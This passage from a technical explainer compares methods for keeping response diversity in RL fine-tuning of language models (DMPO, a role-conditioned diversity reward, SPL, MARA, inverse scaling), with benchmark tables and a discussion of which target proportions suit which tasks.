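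The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL, but the two are only loosely similar. Squared error penalises too much and too little probability equally, whereas the forward KL penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response in the target distribution approaches zero. The group also comes from the policy, so it never includes solutions the policy has stopped producing.

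DMPO also computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, which hides most of the imbalance. If two 300-token solutions differ by 0.1 nats per token, one is e^30, or about 10^13, times as likely as the other, but their DMPO shares differ by only 11%. Even a perfect match would therefore not make the probabilities of whole responses proportional to e^(r/α), contrary to what the paper states.

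DMPO improved results. The main test was a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes. Each score was the solution's quality relative to a standard solver's, or zero if the solution was invalid.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimisation problems with images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| Mathematics, average accuracy on six tests | 42.5% | 44.5% |

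None of these scores measures how many different solutions the model finds, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. *Beyond Mode Collapse* calls this structured diversity, but better optimisation would explain the scores equally well. On the problems with images, the matching term alone scored 38.5% and a version with Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6%, both about the same as GRPO, so the gain depended on combining squared error with the ordinary reward objective.

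### Rewarding difference in meaning

A developer can also define diversity explicitly and reward it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B under numbered roles ("You are role 3") and rewards each role for an answer whose meaning is far from the nearest answer by another role. Only answers that pass a quality threshold can earn this reward, and the threshold depends on how well the starting model does on the same prompt.

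When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. On a set of open-ended prompts, its diversity in meaning was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to varied, high-quality responses. Training rewarded distance in meaning directly, so a high score on such a measure is expected. Average accuracy on general tests was also 7 points higher than DivPO's. Leaving out the role number restores ordinary single-answer behaviour, which is useful for questions with one right answer.

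### Which proportions to aim for

These are the exact targets in the running example. SPL uses β = 0.05 and ω = 0.1, and the two methods with a KL penalty use β = 0.1. The inverse-scaling row has no penalty. The last column gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once.

| Method | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Samples to see B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL penalty | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.01% | 47 |
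| Filtering | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0 | 47 |
| SPL | 79.5% | 20.5% | 0.005% | 14 |
| MARA | 50% | 50% | 0.005% | 5 |
| Inverse scaling | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 |

Keeping the reference model's proportions makes sense when they carry information. A response may be rare because it is awkward or because its reasoning is odd, and a checker that tests only the final answer won't detect either. Filtering suits theorem proving because it keeps rare proofs and a computer can make hundreds of attempts.

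Equal shares are better when the user wants a list of possibilities and has no reason to trust the model's tendencies, as with random choices or hypotheses that fit the same data. Inverse scaling is the natural choice if a program can detect when two answers are the same. MARA doesn't need that check, but it needs a reward that gives low scores to bad text as well as wrong answers.

Population preferences matter for questions of value or taste, where a model that always gives the majority view misrepresents everyone else. They are a poor guide to facts. If 20% of raters prefer a false statement, a policy that matches them will assert it 20% of the time. Disagreement can also come from rater error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dialogue data they used, and that much of this is probably noise. If so, favouring the majority corrects mistakes. Slocum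 and colleagues got their best results from settings between standard DPO and full proportionality.
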